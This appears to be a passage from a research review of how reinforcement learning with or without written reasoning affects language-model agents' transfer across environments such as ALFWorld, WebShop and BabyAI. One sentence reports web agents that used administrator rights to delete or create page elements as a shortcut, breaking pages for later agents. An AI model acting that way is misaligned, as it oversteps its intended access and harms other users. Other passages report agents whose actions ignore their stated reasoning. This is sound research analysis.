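The smaller model also shows that a low score in an unfamiliar mode can be misleading. Its accuracy on GPQA without the thinking block was 4.2%, while guessing among the four options would earn about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that many of its answers were not in a usable form. After the first stage of training, on mathematics alone, it scored 32.9%. If V2's early attempts at WebShop without thinking failed for a similar reason, training in ScienceWorld could have fixed the format and raised the WebShop score well above *b*.

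### Training with reasoning, testing without it

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite combination in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. Their agents are robot arms controlled by models that receive a camera image and an instruction. The models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so this work involves actions but no reinforcement learning.

Before each movement, a reasoning model of this kind writes a plan, the current subtask, the positions of objects and its gripper, and the direction to move. Such models usually have to learn to write this text from annotated examples, because a prompt alone is not enough. This rules out one of the six cells, since a robot model trained only on actions has not learned to write out its reasoning at test time.

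The team compared models trained without reasoning with models that always used it, and tried several ways of training with reasoning and dropping it at test time. In "reasoning dropout", some training examples include the reasoning and others contain only the action, so the model learns to act with or without it. In "reasoning pre-training", the model first learns to write the reasoning and then learns to produce actions alone. The team tested the models on LIBERO-90, a simulation with 90 tasks, and on Bridge tasks with a real robot arm.

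| Training | Reasoning at test | LIBERO-90 success (%) | Bridge success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | off | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Reasoning before actions | on | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning dropout | off | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning pre-training | off | 72.8 | 69.4 |

In the simulation, reasoning in both training and testing raised the model's success rate by 9.2 points. The dropout model gained 9.0 points without reasoning at test time, so nearly all the benefit came from training. This also held when the team moved objects outside their usual positions and added distracting ones. In that setting, the dropout model succeeded 69.1% of the time without reasoning, compared with 68.2% for the model that reasoned and 58.9% for the one trained only on actions.

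On the real robot, reasoning in both training and test added 27 points, and the dropout model kept about 10 of them. With about 111 trials per model, the standard errors are between 4 and 5 points, so the 10-point gain is uncertain. The 17 points the model lost by not reasoning at test time are harder to attribute to chance. Pre-training preserved about 19 points of the gain.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the variety of the tasks. Reasoning in LIBERO-90 varies little for a given task, so a model can learn it during training and no longer needs to write it out, whereas the Bridge data cover thousands of tasks. In the Bridge tests, the silent dropout model tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Writing down the object's position or the reason for the movement might have prevented these mistakes. When the instruction was to reach for a ketchup bottle,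 a wrench or a mallet, the model with reasoning on succeeded in 66.7% of trials and the dropout model in 22.2%. But written reasoning was not always necessary for unfamiliar objects. The dropout model succeeded in 83.3% of trials at putting a watermelon on a towel, compared with 66.7% for the reasoning model.

Another comparison isolates what the model gains by learning to write the reasoning. In a variant called scaffolding, the model could read the annotated reasoning in some training examples but was not trained to produce it. In the notation used earlier, this trains π(a | s, z) but not π(z | s). The scaffolding model reached 70.3% success on LIBERO-90 without reasoning at test time, well below the dropout model's 76.4%. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens reduced success to about 64%, below that of the model trained only on actions. In this setting, the benefit therefore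 depended on learning to produce informative text, and extra computation alone did not provide it.

A reinforcement learning agent might not benefit in the same way. The robot models learned from annotations that supplied correct facts about the scene, some taken directly from the simulator, and a reward for the final outcome does not contain that information. Liu and colleagues' agents had only such a reward and their own reasoning, which included passages as confused as the one about drawer 5.

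The closest evidence for language agents comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who found that training with reasoning also improved direct actions. Practice in one mode carried over to the other, as it did for the robots. The team attributes this partly to the length of the prompt. In agent tasks, the prompt is often much longer than the reasoning and accounts for most of the attention and of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights. Training with reasoning can therefore strengthen the direct path from situation to action, so the agents that Liu and colleagues trained this way in ALFWorld would not necessarily have been helpless without reasoning.

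### Models that go on reasoning in the off mode

All of these comparisons assume that switching reasoning off stops the model from reasoning in text. Many recent models are hybrids, which a user can switch between a reasoning mode and a direct mode with a tag in the prompt. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared the direct mode of one hybrid, Qwen3-8B, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode, on mathematics and science questions. It found that hybrid models only partly suppress their reasoning in direct mode. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the direct mode of released hybrids as a softened form of thinking. Both papers study question answering rather than agents, and they mainly examine supervised finetuning.

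In an agent experiment, such leakage would blur the distinction between the two test columns. A hybrid model that writes a few sentences of planning before its action is still drawing *z* before *a*, and a good score would wrongly suggest that it can manage without written reasoning. A penalty can discourage this during training. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* subtracts 0.1 whenever a response breaks the required action format. An initial policy, or an agent trained only with reasoning on, has had no penalty for this before its test with reasoning off. To measure these two missing scores in the reasoning-off column properly, an experimenter would have to force the output to begin with the action, or at least report how much other text the agent wrote.

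## Heuristics that fit only the training environment

The missing scores would show how much harm training without reasoning does, but not what causes it. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent without reasoning masters its training environment by finding patterns specific to it, which are "brittle and not transferrable", and that having to write out its reasoning makes a model less likely to overfit to shallow rules. They did not look for such rules in their agents' behaviour, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

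### What counts as a brittle heuristic

A brittle heuristic is a rule that earns reward because of a regularity in the training environment and fails where that regularity is absent. To show that an agent relies on such a rule, an experimenter has to identify the regularity, remove it while keeping the task and commands the same, and find that the agent succeeds less often. A low score in a different environment is not enough, because it can have other causes.

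An agent may just have local knowledge. If knives in the training rooms are usually in drawers, it makes sense to look there first. This becomes a brittle heuristic when the agent keeps opening drawers after finding them empty. An agent may also know what to do in a new environment but fail to write it as a command the environment accepts (an interface failure). Or it may have forgotten how to do something the initial policy could do. A different test would reveal each of these.

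| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle heuristic | Move the objects in the training environment | The agent keeps to its old search and fails |
| Local knowledge | Move the objects in the training environment | The agent tries the usual place, then looks elsewhere |
| Interface failure | Translate the agent's commands into those of the new environment | Success returns |
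| Forgetting | Translate the agent's commands into those of the new environment | Success stays below the initial policy's |

*Align While Search* (2025) describes household searches in rooms that resembled the training rooms but had objects in different places. The agents were trained by supervised finetuning, not reinforcement learning. Over half of their failures followed a search sequence like those in the training data, which is consistent with a brittle heuristic. But we can't attribute the failures to this habit without knowing how many successful searches followed the same sequences. The base model, GPT-4o-mini, also searched repetitively before any finetuning, so training may have preserved the habit rather than created it.

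An agent could learn to choose actions by copying them from a list in its prompt. The example prompts of Liu and colleagues list the permitted actions in all four environments, so such an agent would still have something to copy in a new environment. In ScienceWorld, it would also have to fill in templates such as "connect OBJ to OBJ" from a list of objects. In WebShop, it could copy the clicks but not the search queries. Copying is a brittle heuristic if removing the list makes the agent fail even in its training environment. If the agent fails only where the commands are unfamiliar, the problem is the unfamiliar interface.

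**Buying the first plausible product** works in WebShop if the search engine usually ranks a suitable product near the top. An experimenter could test whether an agent relies on this rule by shuffling the search results. The rule can't explain a drop in performance in ALFWorld, where there is nothing to buy, but a broader version, such as acting on the first object that roughly fits the request, could lower performance there.

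A rule that depends on something found only in the training environment would never apply elsewhere, so it would not affect the agent's other abilities. Such a rule could explain why training gains do not transfer, but most of the scores that need explaining are losses. To cause a loss, a rule has to apply in the new environment and lead to the wrong action.

### How outcome reward selects a rule

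A successful attempt earns the same outcome reward whether the agent followed a narrow rule or a general procedure. GRPO can then favour the rule. In an invented example, an agent has to find a knife, which is on a countertop in this room and in most of the training rooms. In four of its eight attempts, the agent checks only the countertops, and three of these succeed. In the other four, it searches the whole room, but two of these run out of turns.

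With five successes out of eight, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each success has an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The totals for the two methods are:

- countertops only: 3 × 0.77 − 1 × 1.29 ≈ +1.03;
- full search: 2 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29 ≈ −1.03.

Training therefore makes the countertop rule more likely and the full search less likely, although the full search would work in more rooms.

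The effect reverses when the knife is somewhere else. If all four countertop attempts fail and two of the four full searches succeed, the totals are −2.31 for the rule and +2.31 for the search. With this mix of attempts, the rule gains overall only if the knife is on a countertop in more than about 69% of rooms (2.31 / 3.34).

Once the rule has become common, the agent may check only the countertops in all eight attempts. If the knife is elsewhere, all eight fail, so the agent learns nothing from the rooms that could correct it. The calculation leaves out the clipping and the KL penalty, which slow the process, but they do so for narrow and general rules alike.

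The penalty for invalid actions may favour copying in a similar way. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, but one scores 9.9 instead of 10 because it includes an invalid action. Liu and colleagues' formula gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, because dividing by the very small standard deviation magnifies the difference. This negative advantage applies to every token in the attempt, including the reasoning that solved the task. Copying commands from the list is an easy way to avoid the penalty.

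Two studies show parts of this process in real training. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tracked agents during reinforcement learning in Sokoban, Sudoku and the grid game FrozenLake. The success rate of the agents' most probable attempt barely rose, while their success rate across several sampled attempts fell steadily. The agents had settled on fewer ways of solving the puzzles, as the example predicts, although the scores do not show whether those were narrow rules. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), agents with administrator rights learned to create or delete page elements to save clicks. This shortcut would fail without those rights, and it also broke the pages for later agents.

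### Why reasoning might prevent this

The claim that written reasoning protects an agent from brittle heuristics depends on several premises:

1. The training environment has regularities that make narrow rules pay.
2. Without written reasoning, training tends to link surface features of the situation directly to actions.
3. With written reasoning, the model works from the goal and the observation to an action, and reward strengthens this procedure.
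4. The action continues to depend on the reasoning throughout training.
5. In a new environment, the model can reason in the same way about different content.

Such regularities plausibly exist, since developers build these environments from templates. The premise about direct links is less certain, because a network can make inferences internally without writing them down. An agent with reasoning off therefore does not have to rely on surface features. The V2 agent trained in ScienceWorld without reasoning kept about 70% of its initial cross-domain success.

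Reward strengthens good reasoning only if good reasoning leads to success more often than bad reasoning does. The passage about drawer 5 shows how an agent can reason badly and still choose a permitted action. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that later checkpoints were less likely to change their action in response to their reasoning, which is evidence against the premise that actions keep depending on reasoning. A direct rule can therefore develop even when the agent reasons before every action.

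No experiment has yet tested the whole argument. To do so, researchers would need to find a particular rule in agents trained without reasoning and show that the rule is less common in agents trained with reasoning.

### Heuristics in written reasoning

A model's reasoning can express a heuristic as easily as a general skill. If knives are usually in drawers during training, reward will strengthen both the reasoning "Knives are usually in drawers, so I'll open a drawer" and the action that follows. Stating the rule does not make the model check whether it applies in a new environment.

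The WebShop example that Liu and colleagues print comes close to this. The agent has to buy a tuxedo shirt in size small for under $30. It leaves the page of a linen shirt that has no small size, searches again, and gets the same shirt as the first result. It correctly notes that none of the products on the page match, but reasons that it should look at them before going to the next page, and clicks the linen shirt again. This may not be a habit from training, because the agent was prompted to prefer products on the current page. But it used its reasoning only to justify a poor choice, even though that reasoning contained the information needed to avoid it.

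*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The team used reinforcement learning to train agents that reason in text and can call tools such as web search and code execution. They added cues to the training questions that correlated with a particular tool but had nothing to do with whether the agent needed it. When the test questions kept the cue but did not require the tool, unnecessary tool calls increased by up to 39%. This is a good test for a brittle heuristic because it removes one known regularity and leaves the interface unchanged. Written reasoning did not stop the agents from learning this heuristic. An extra reward from a language model that judged whether each tool call was necessary largely suppressed it without hurting task performance.

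*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) found a similar problem with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single questions rather than agent tasks, using REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across a training batch instead of across attempts at one question. The model received a reward of 0.1 for writing its reasoning and answer in the required format and 1 for a correct answer. They trained seven models on different combinations of three datasets and tested all of them on questions from a fourth, OpenToM.

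| Trained on one dataset | Accuracy on it before (%) | Accuracy on it after (%) | OpenToM after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 44.4 | 82.9 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 27.0 | 91.5 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 |

The untrained model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when prompted to reason, and none of the seven models scored higher than 61.8%, so the large gains on the training datasets hardly transferred.

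Scores on HiToM suggest that the model had learned something other than how to track beliefs. HiToM consists of stories built from templates, in which characters move objects between rooms. A first-order question asks where a character thinks an object is. A fourth-order question asks where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. Before training, the model scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which were not in its training data. Training only on fourth-order questions lowered first-order accuracy to 35.0%.

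Sarangi and Salam think the model exploited patterns in the templates that are stronger in the higher-order questions. This is plausible, since someone who could follow four levels of belief should be able to follow one. But they infer these patterns from the scores without identifying them, so their study is weaker evidence of a particular heuristic than the tool experiment is.

Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions did not help the model when the question format changed. The trained model answered over 90% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. When it had to list all the characters who knew something in the same conversations, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. It could still write lists about as well as before, so the lack of improvement was not simply a formatting problem.

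These results show that small models can learn narrow rules with reasoning on, but neither study trained a matching model without reasoning, so reasoning may still have some protective effect. A model might drop a rule more easily after writing it down, since it can compare the written rule with what it observes next, though this did not happen in the shopping example.

### Five environments and the BabyAI case

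Xi and colleagues provide the broadest set of results for agents with reasoning on. In March 2026, they reported training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately in each of five environments and testing every agent in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA, BabyAI and TextCraft, in which an agent crafts Minecraft items from recipes. They ran each test task eight times, with up to 20 turns per attempt, and averaged the results. The table shows changes in points from the initial policy.

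| Trained in | 3B, in-domain | 3B, mean of the other four | 7B, in-domain | 7B, mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

The overall cross-domain gains of 3.32 and 3.44 points are small next to mean in-domain gains of about 51 and 41. Still, 28 of the 40 cross-domain scores rose, so training in one environment usually helped a little in the others. The paper was retitled *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The new abstract describes transfer as "unstable", while the March version uses "weaker". "Weaker" fits these scores better, and the new abstract gives no revised figures.

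The 7B agent trained in BabyAI had the largest loss, with its WebShop score falling from 28.59 to 10.25. Of the five environments, only BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and lost some of its ability to reason over many turns, so it could not produce valid actions elsewhere.

If so, the agent should also have got worse in the other environments without such a list, but its ALFWorld score rose from 26.56 to 28.13 and its TextCraft score from 33.63 to 39.25, while SearchQA fell by less than two points. The 3B model, trained with the same lists, nearly doubled its WebShop score. The list also doesn't solve the task on its own. In one published example, the agent must go to a yellow ball that is not in view, so none of the listed actions mentions it and the agent has to explore.

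The team also trained agents in two environments in a row. An agent that had already trained in WebShop scored 86.50 in WebShop before BabyAI training and 86.38 afterwards. Getting used to the list therefore did not prevent an agent from shopping if it already knew the shop's commands well. Agents that had first trained in TextCraft or ALFWorld lost between 9 and 15 points in WebShop after BabyAI training. When the 7B agent trained in BabyAI then trained in SearchQA, its WebShop score recovered to 33.71, above where it had started. SearchQA also has a search command, so practising part of the interface may have been enough to restore the score, but SearchQA also teaches skills that are useful for shopping.

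Two students tested the list explanation in a project report for a Stanford reinforcement learning course. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI, either with the list at every turn or with only a few fixed examples of valid actions. Both versions gained about 5 points in BabyAI, and both solved 1.3% of ALFWorld games, the same share as the untrained model. The agent trained with the list scored 32.1 in BabyAI when it had the list at test time and 27.3 when it did not, so it made some use of the list but did not depend on it. Adding a list to ALFWorld did not help either agent.

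The students' experiment is too limited to establish their conclusion that the interface did not cause the failure to transfer. On ALFWorld, a score of 1.3% is one game out of 80, so a loss could not have shown up there. They trained each version only once, used the smaller model and did not test WebShop, where the 7B model had its large loss. Their test without the list is still useful, because it changed one feature of the training environment and the drop was only modest.

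One ALFWorld example looks like both a brittle heuristic and an interface failure. The agent had to heat an apple and put it in the bin. It went to the fridge, found no apple and took a potato instead. It then got stuck repeating actions that had no effect, and referred to "refrigerator 1" when the object's name was "fridge 1". Taking the first available object might be a habit learned in BabyAI, but a weak model might do the same without that training.

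### How much a new interface can cost

Changing an interface can ruin an agent's performance even when the task stays the same. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) tested AgentLM-7B, an agent trained by supervised finetuning, in WebShop. Renaming the commands "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut the agent's reward from 78.9 to 5.5, although the products, instructions and pages were unchanged.

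The team then trained the agent to act the same way whatever the commands were called, without further practice in the shop. Its reward with the new names rose to 76.0. The agent had therefore kept its ability to shop but had been unable to use it through the renamed commands. It is risky to interpret a WebShop score of 0.8%, like that of the V1 agent trained in ALFWorld without reasoning, as evidence of a brittle heuristic or of forgetting, because an interface failure could produce a similar score.

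*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes tests that could help distinguish these cases by renaming the commands in several environments, once with synonyms and once with meaningless codes. In ALFWorld, for example, "take" becomes "grab" or "z2". An agent that understands the commands should manage the synonyms, and one that reads the instructions carefully should manage the codes too. An agent that has only memorised the original words will fail with both.

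AgentLM-7B was trained with supervised learning, which may tie an agent more closely to the exact wording of its examples. Its failure does not show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect, or whether reasoning reduces it.

### Long observations and distracting text

Liu and colleagues linked smaller losses to training environments with longer observations and longer tasks. They measured both lengths from 128 attempts by V2 in each environment. They think a lot of text forces an agent to pick out what matters.

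Training in Sokoban did comparatively little damage to performance in other environments, and a smaller in-domain gain does not explain why. After 150 steps, the agents trained in Sokoban had gained only about 36 points there, compared with 47 and 61 for those trained in ALFWorld. Doubling the Sokoban training to 300 steps raised the in-domain gain to about 65 to 68 points, but the V2 agent's total across the three other environments fell only from 67.0 to 64.1.

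The length of an observation is only a rough measure of how much information it contains. In the Sokoban example, 20 of the 23 wall coordinates describe the outer border of the grid. An agent can learn to ignore these without getting any better at finding important details in text.

The team then added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts, leaving the tasks, commands and rewards unchanged. In ALFWorld, the text described made-up objects, such as a dusty jar near the sink. In WebShop, it included advertisements and unsuitable products. The team chose the amount of text by increasing it until in-domain success dropped noticeably.

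The table shows the sum of each agent's success rates in the environments it did not train in. As in the comparison of reasoning on and off, the printed gains for V1 do not follow the paper's definition, so the table also gives recalculated gains. The paper's text gives a third figure, 7.0%, for V1 trained in ALFWorld.

| Run | Initial total | Without added text | With added text | Gain | Printed gain |
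|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 trained in ALFWorld | 46.9 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| V1 trained in WebShop | 38.3 | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.0% | 35.5% |
| V1 trained in Sokoban | 60.2 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 29.6% | 42.5% |
| V2 trained in ALFWorld | 70.4 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| V2 trained in WebShop | 54.0 | 39.8 | 53.1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| V2 trained in Sokoban | 78.2 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 5.7% | 5.7% |

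The added text helped in all six runs, while in-domain success changed by no more than 4 points. Eleven of the 15 individual cross-domain scores rose, one stayed the same and three fell, including two Sokoban scores of V1 agents. All six totals remained below the initial policy's, so the text improved retention but did not produce overall transfer.

This is better evidence than the comparison of four environments, because only the observations changed. It fits the idea that agents learn rules that depend on the exact appearance of the training text, such as choosing the object in a particular position. Random sentences would make such rules less reliable, so training would reinforce them less.

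But the added text could have helped in other ways. It gave agents practice with longer observations, which may help in WebShop regardless of which rules they had learned. It may also have changed how far training moved the model from its initial policy, and so how much the model forgot. The team did not check whether any particular rule had become less common.

The experiment also provides little evidence that reasoning protects against brittle heuristics, because the agents reasoned in all six runs. If the added text did work by discouraging such heuristics, these agents must have been learning some despite their reasoning. Repeating the experiment with reasoning off would show whether the added text helps agents more when they don't reason.

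A more direct test would be to return the pairs of agents that Liu and colleagues trained in ALFWorld to that environment, with the same commands but with objects in unusual places. The interface would be familiar, and the agents would not need their old shopping skills. If brittle heuristics explain why agents trained without reasoning do worse elsewhere, their success rate should also fall more in the rearranged rooms than that of agents trained with reasoning.

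## Skills that reasoning could carry to a new environment

Brittle heuristics can't explain why an agent scores higher than its initial policy in an unfamiliar environment. The agent must have learned something in training that is useful there too. If written reasoning gives agents practice in general procedures, agents trained with reasoning should sometimes improve in environments where they never trained, and should visibly use those procedures there.

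### What would show a transferable skill

A transferable skill is a procedure that raises success in environments whose content and actions differ from those in training. To show that an agent has one, experimenters must show that it outperforms the initial policy in an environment it wasn't trained in, with both tested in the same mode. They must also identify a behaviour that became more common during training and show that the gain depends on it. If it does, the gain should shrink when they stop the agent from using that behaviour.

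Suppose an agent trained in ALFWorld learns to keep track of where it has searched. In WebShop, the same skill would stop it from reopening products it has rejected. If the trained agent reopens fewer rejected products and buys the right product more often, it has probably carried the skill over. If it buys the right product more often but reopens just as many, something else caused the gain. For example, it may have become better at writing valid actions, which would help in almost any environment.

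The runs of Liu and colleagues contain almost no gains of this kind, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

### Four premises

The case that written reasoning carries skills to a new environment rests on four premises:

1. The agent's actions depend on its reasoning.
2. The reasoning draws on knowledge that applies in many environments.
3. Reward strengthens procedures that are useful in many environments.
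4. A new environment leads the agent to use those procedures again.

Some evidence that actions depend on reasoning comes from multi-armed bandits, games in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma2 models 10 buttons and 50 turns, without training them on the game. When the models reasoned before each press, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about 40% of the buttons and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models about 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. But the models did not always act on what they wrote. After correctly calculating which button a standard algorithm would choose, the largest model still, 64% of the time, pressed the best button it had already tried.

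The premise about shared knowledge is plausible because models learn from text about kitchens, shops and laboratories, and they reason in similar language. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways for an agent to write down what it sees in an image. Ordinary language worked best for general tasks, exact coordinates for moving objects with a robot arm, and abstract symbols worked worst. The team thinks that ordinary language lets the model use more of what it learned in pretraining. But a model has this knowledge whether or not it writes anything, so it could look for a knife in a kitchen drawer without first writing that knives are kept in kitchens.

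Reward can strengthen a useful general procedure. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma2 model by reinforcement learning with reasoning on, it learned to try more of the buttons. But reward can also strengthen a rule that works only in the training rooms, such as checking only the countertops. It may also remove steps that other environments need. After Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy BabyAI tasks, its attempts at those tasks took 4.2 turns instead of 10.8, and it wrote about a third less text per turn. This made it more efficient in BabyAI, but it may have dropped checks it would need in a shop.

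Whether an agent uses its skills in a new environment seems to depend on the environment. For each environment, Xi and colleagues tested eight agents that had trained elsewhere. All eight improved in BabyAI and all eight in TextCraft, but six improved in WebShop and three each in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They note that BabyAI and TextCraft require less background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA check actions strictly and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld's message "Nothing happens" gives the agent no clue about what to change.

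Even if all four premises hold, they don't explain how reasoning would help. It could activate abilities the model already has, divide a task into familiar steps, or help the agent recover when its first attempt fails.

### Activating abilities the model already has

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat thinking as a kind of action. A thought changes the agent's internal "thought state", which affects how the agent acts next, but it produces no reward and does not change the environment. In their model, an agent can contain several policies and use a thought to switch between them.

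Let v(s, τ) be the reward the agent can expect in situation s with thought state τ, and let a thought change τ to τ′. Because thinking takes a step, the model multiplies later reward by a discount γ, which is below 1. Training makes the agent think first only if

γ · v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

In their example, an agent stands in a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end. It starts in a thought state in which it walks left, and thinking switches it to one in which it walks right. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and walking right from the current position is worth 0.59, thinking first and then walking right is worth 0.53, because thinking takes one step. Walking left is worth nothing, so the agent learns to think. Further training then teaches it to walk right in both thought states. Walking right immediately is worth 0.59, so thinking first now only delays the reward.

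Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in their model never thinks, because the agent could take the action it would choose after thinking without the delay. Thinking is therefore useful only while the agent's direct choices are still poor. This fits the in-domain results of Liu and colleagues, whose agents often learned to do without reasoning. Reasoning might matter more in a new environment, where direct choices are poor again. Unlike thinking in the model, a language agent's reasoning uses up no turns, and GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training need not remove reasoning that has become useless.

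One experiment tested the idea with four small agents in a 5 × 5 grid. The agents could move, or output the symbols A and B, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, two of the agents imitated a player that went to the bottom-right corner after A and to the top-left corner after B. All four then trained by reinforcement learning on a new task: visiting the bottom-right corner and then the top-left one. They received a reward only for completing both parts.

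| Agent | Pretrained | Can output A and B | Result on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-Think | yes | yes | learned fastest |
| Pretrained-NoThink | yes | no | began to learn, but much more slowly |
| Scratch-Think | no | yes | did not learn |
| Scratch-NoThink | no | no | did not learn |

The two agents that could output symbols differed only in pretraining, so the symbols were useless to an agent that had no abilities for them to activate. Of the two pretrained agents, the one that could output symbols was faster, which shows the benefit of the symbols. It learned to output A, go to the bottom right, output B and go to the top left.

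The pretrained agent without symbols still did better than the untrained one, which surprised Hanna and Corrado. They found that ordinary moves could also act as triggers. For example, after two or three moves down, the agent tended to continue to the bottom-right corner. It needed much more training to discover these sequences than to discover a single symbol.

A language agent trained in ALFWorld without reasoning might similarly learn which observations and actions trigger the right behaviour there, but it would not have learned the equivalent triggers in WebShop. An agent with reasoning could write "I should search for the colour and size" and then do so. The grid experiment does not test whether reasoning helps in an environment where an agent has never trained, because all four agents trained on the new task and the experiment measured how fast they learned it.

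The comparison between the pretrained agents also has a problem, because pretraining had taught both to output A and B, so blocking those symbols took away something the agent had practised. The WebShop results of Liu and colleagues probably have the same problem.

### Dividing a task into reusable steps

Written reasoning can also turn one hard decision into several easier ones. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 language models to add five four-digit numbers. When the prompt contained only the problem, no model answered more than 7.2% of the problems correctly. When the prompt also contained the running totals, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 5.1% to 96.1%.

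Adding a number to a running total is a reusable step because it works for a list of any length. However, the experimenters wrote the totals, so each model only had to do the last addition. The test shows that models can use intermediate steps, but not that they would write correct ones or learn to do so from reward.

In VAGEN, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on five kinds of task: Sokoban, the grid game FrozenLake, navigation in a 3D space, moving objects with a robot arm, and reproducing a picture as vector graphics. They used PPO and rewarded the model for following a given format. In one version, the model output only an action. In another, it could reason freely. In a third, called world modelling, it had to describe the current situation, reason about what to do and predict the result.

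The overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.28 without reasoning, 0.67 with free reasoning and 0.76 with world modelling. The untrained model scored 0.21, so training without reasoning added only 0.07. Rewarding accurate descriptions and predictions, and assigning credit turn by turn, raised the score to 0.82.

These gains are in the training environments, and they are much larger than any in-domain benefit that Liu and colleagues found, perhaps because the VAGEN agents had to work out the situation from an image. Liu and colleagues' Sokoban prompts already gave every position in text, so describing the situation would have added little.

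World modelling, in which an agent works out its current state and predicts what its actions will do, could transfer because it is useful in any environment. But an agent can learn to make these predictions with rules that work in only one environment. For example, it could learn to predict how boxes move in Sokoban without getting better at predicting what a search engine will return. To show that the procedure itself transfers, experimenters would have to train agents in one environment, such as Sokoban, and check whether their predictions also improve in another, such as FrozenLake.

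### Recovering from a wrong first guess

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why an agent that has mastered its training tasks may be bad at recovering from mistakes. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

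The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot can't interpret every new map, so part of the situation is hidden from it. Reinforcement learning theory calls a task with hidden information a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call theirs an "epistemic POMDP" because the information is hidden only by gaps in the agent's knowledge.

To define it, let D be what the agent has seen in training. Many possible environments M are consistent with D, each with a probability P(M | D). At test time, the agent is in one of them but doesn't know which. Its expected reward with policy π is the average over all of them:

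J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

Here J_M(π) is the reward that π would earn in environment M. The best policy maximises this average, and it may differ from the best policy in any single environment. The agent also learns something about which environment it is in from each result it sees, so it generally has to change its behaviour during an attempt.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. An agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong guess and can continue until it is right. On the training pictures, the agent learns to give the right answer immediately, so it gets no practice in what to do after a wrong one. On a new picture, it either guesses correctly or repeats the same wrong answer for the rest of the attempt.

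Suppose the agent has 20 guesses at what a new picture shows, and the probabilities are 60% for a shirt, 30% for a coat and 10% for a dress. These numbers are invented, but Ghosh and colleagues discuss the policies.

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 8.0 |
| Guess at random, with the best fixed probabilities | about 1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 |

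Always guessing "shirt" leads to 20 wrong guesses in 40% of cases, an average of 8. Trying the labels from most to least likely leads to one wrong guess for a coat and two for a dress, an average of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. This is the best policy, but it requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. Without memory, the best it can do is guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 60%, 30% and 10%. All three policies would do equally well on training pictures that the agent already knows, so the training reward doesn't favour the best one.

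The team also trained agents on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested them on new levels. Their method trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and combines them, which leaves the agent more possible actions when the policies disagree. It beat PPO on three of the games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO left the agent worse at new mazes than it had been before training. Specialisation can therefore reduce an agent's ability even when the game and its controls stay the same.

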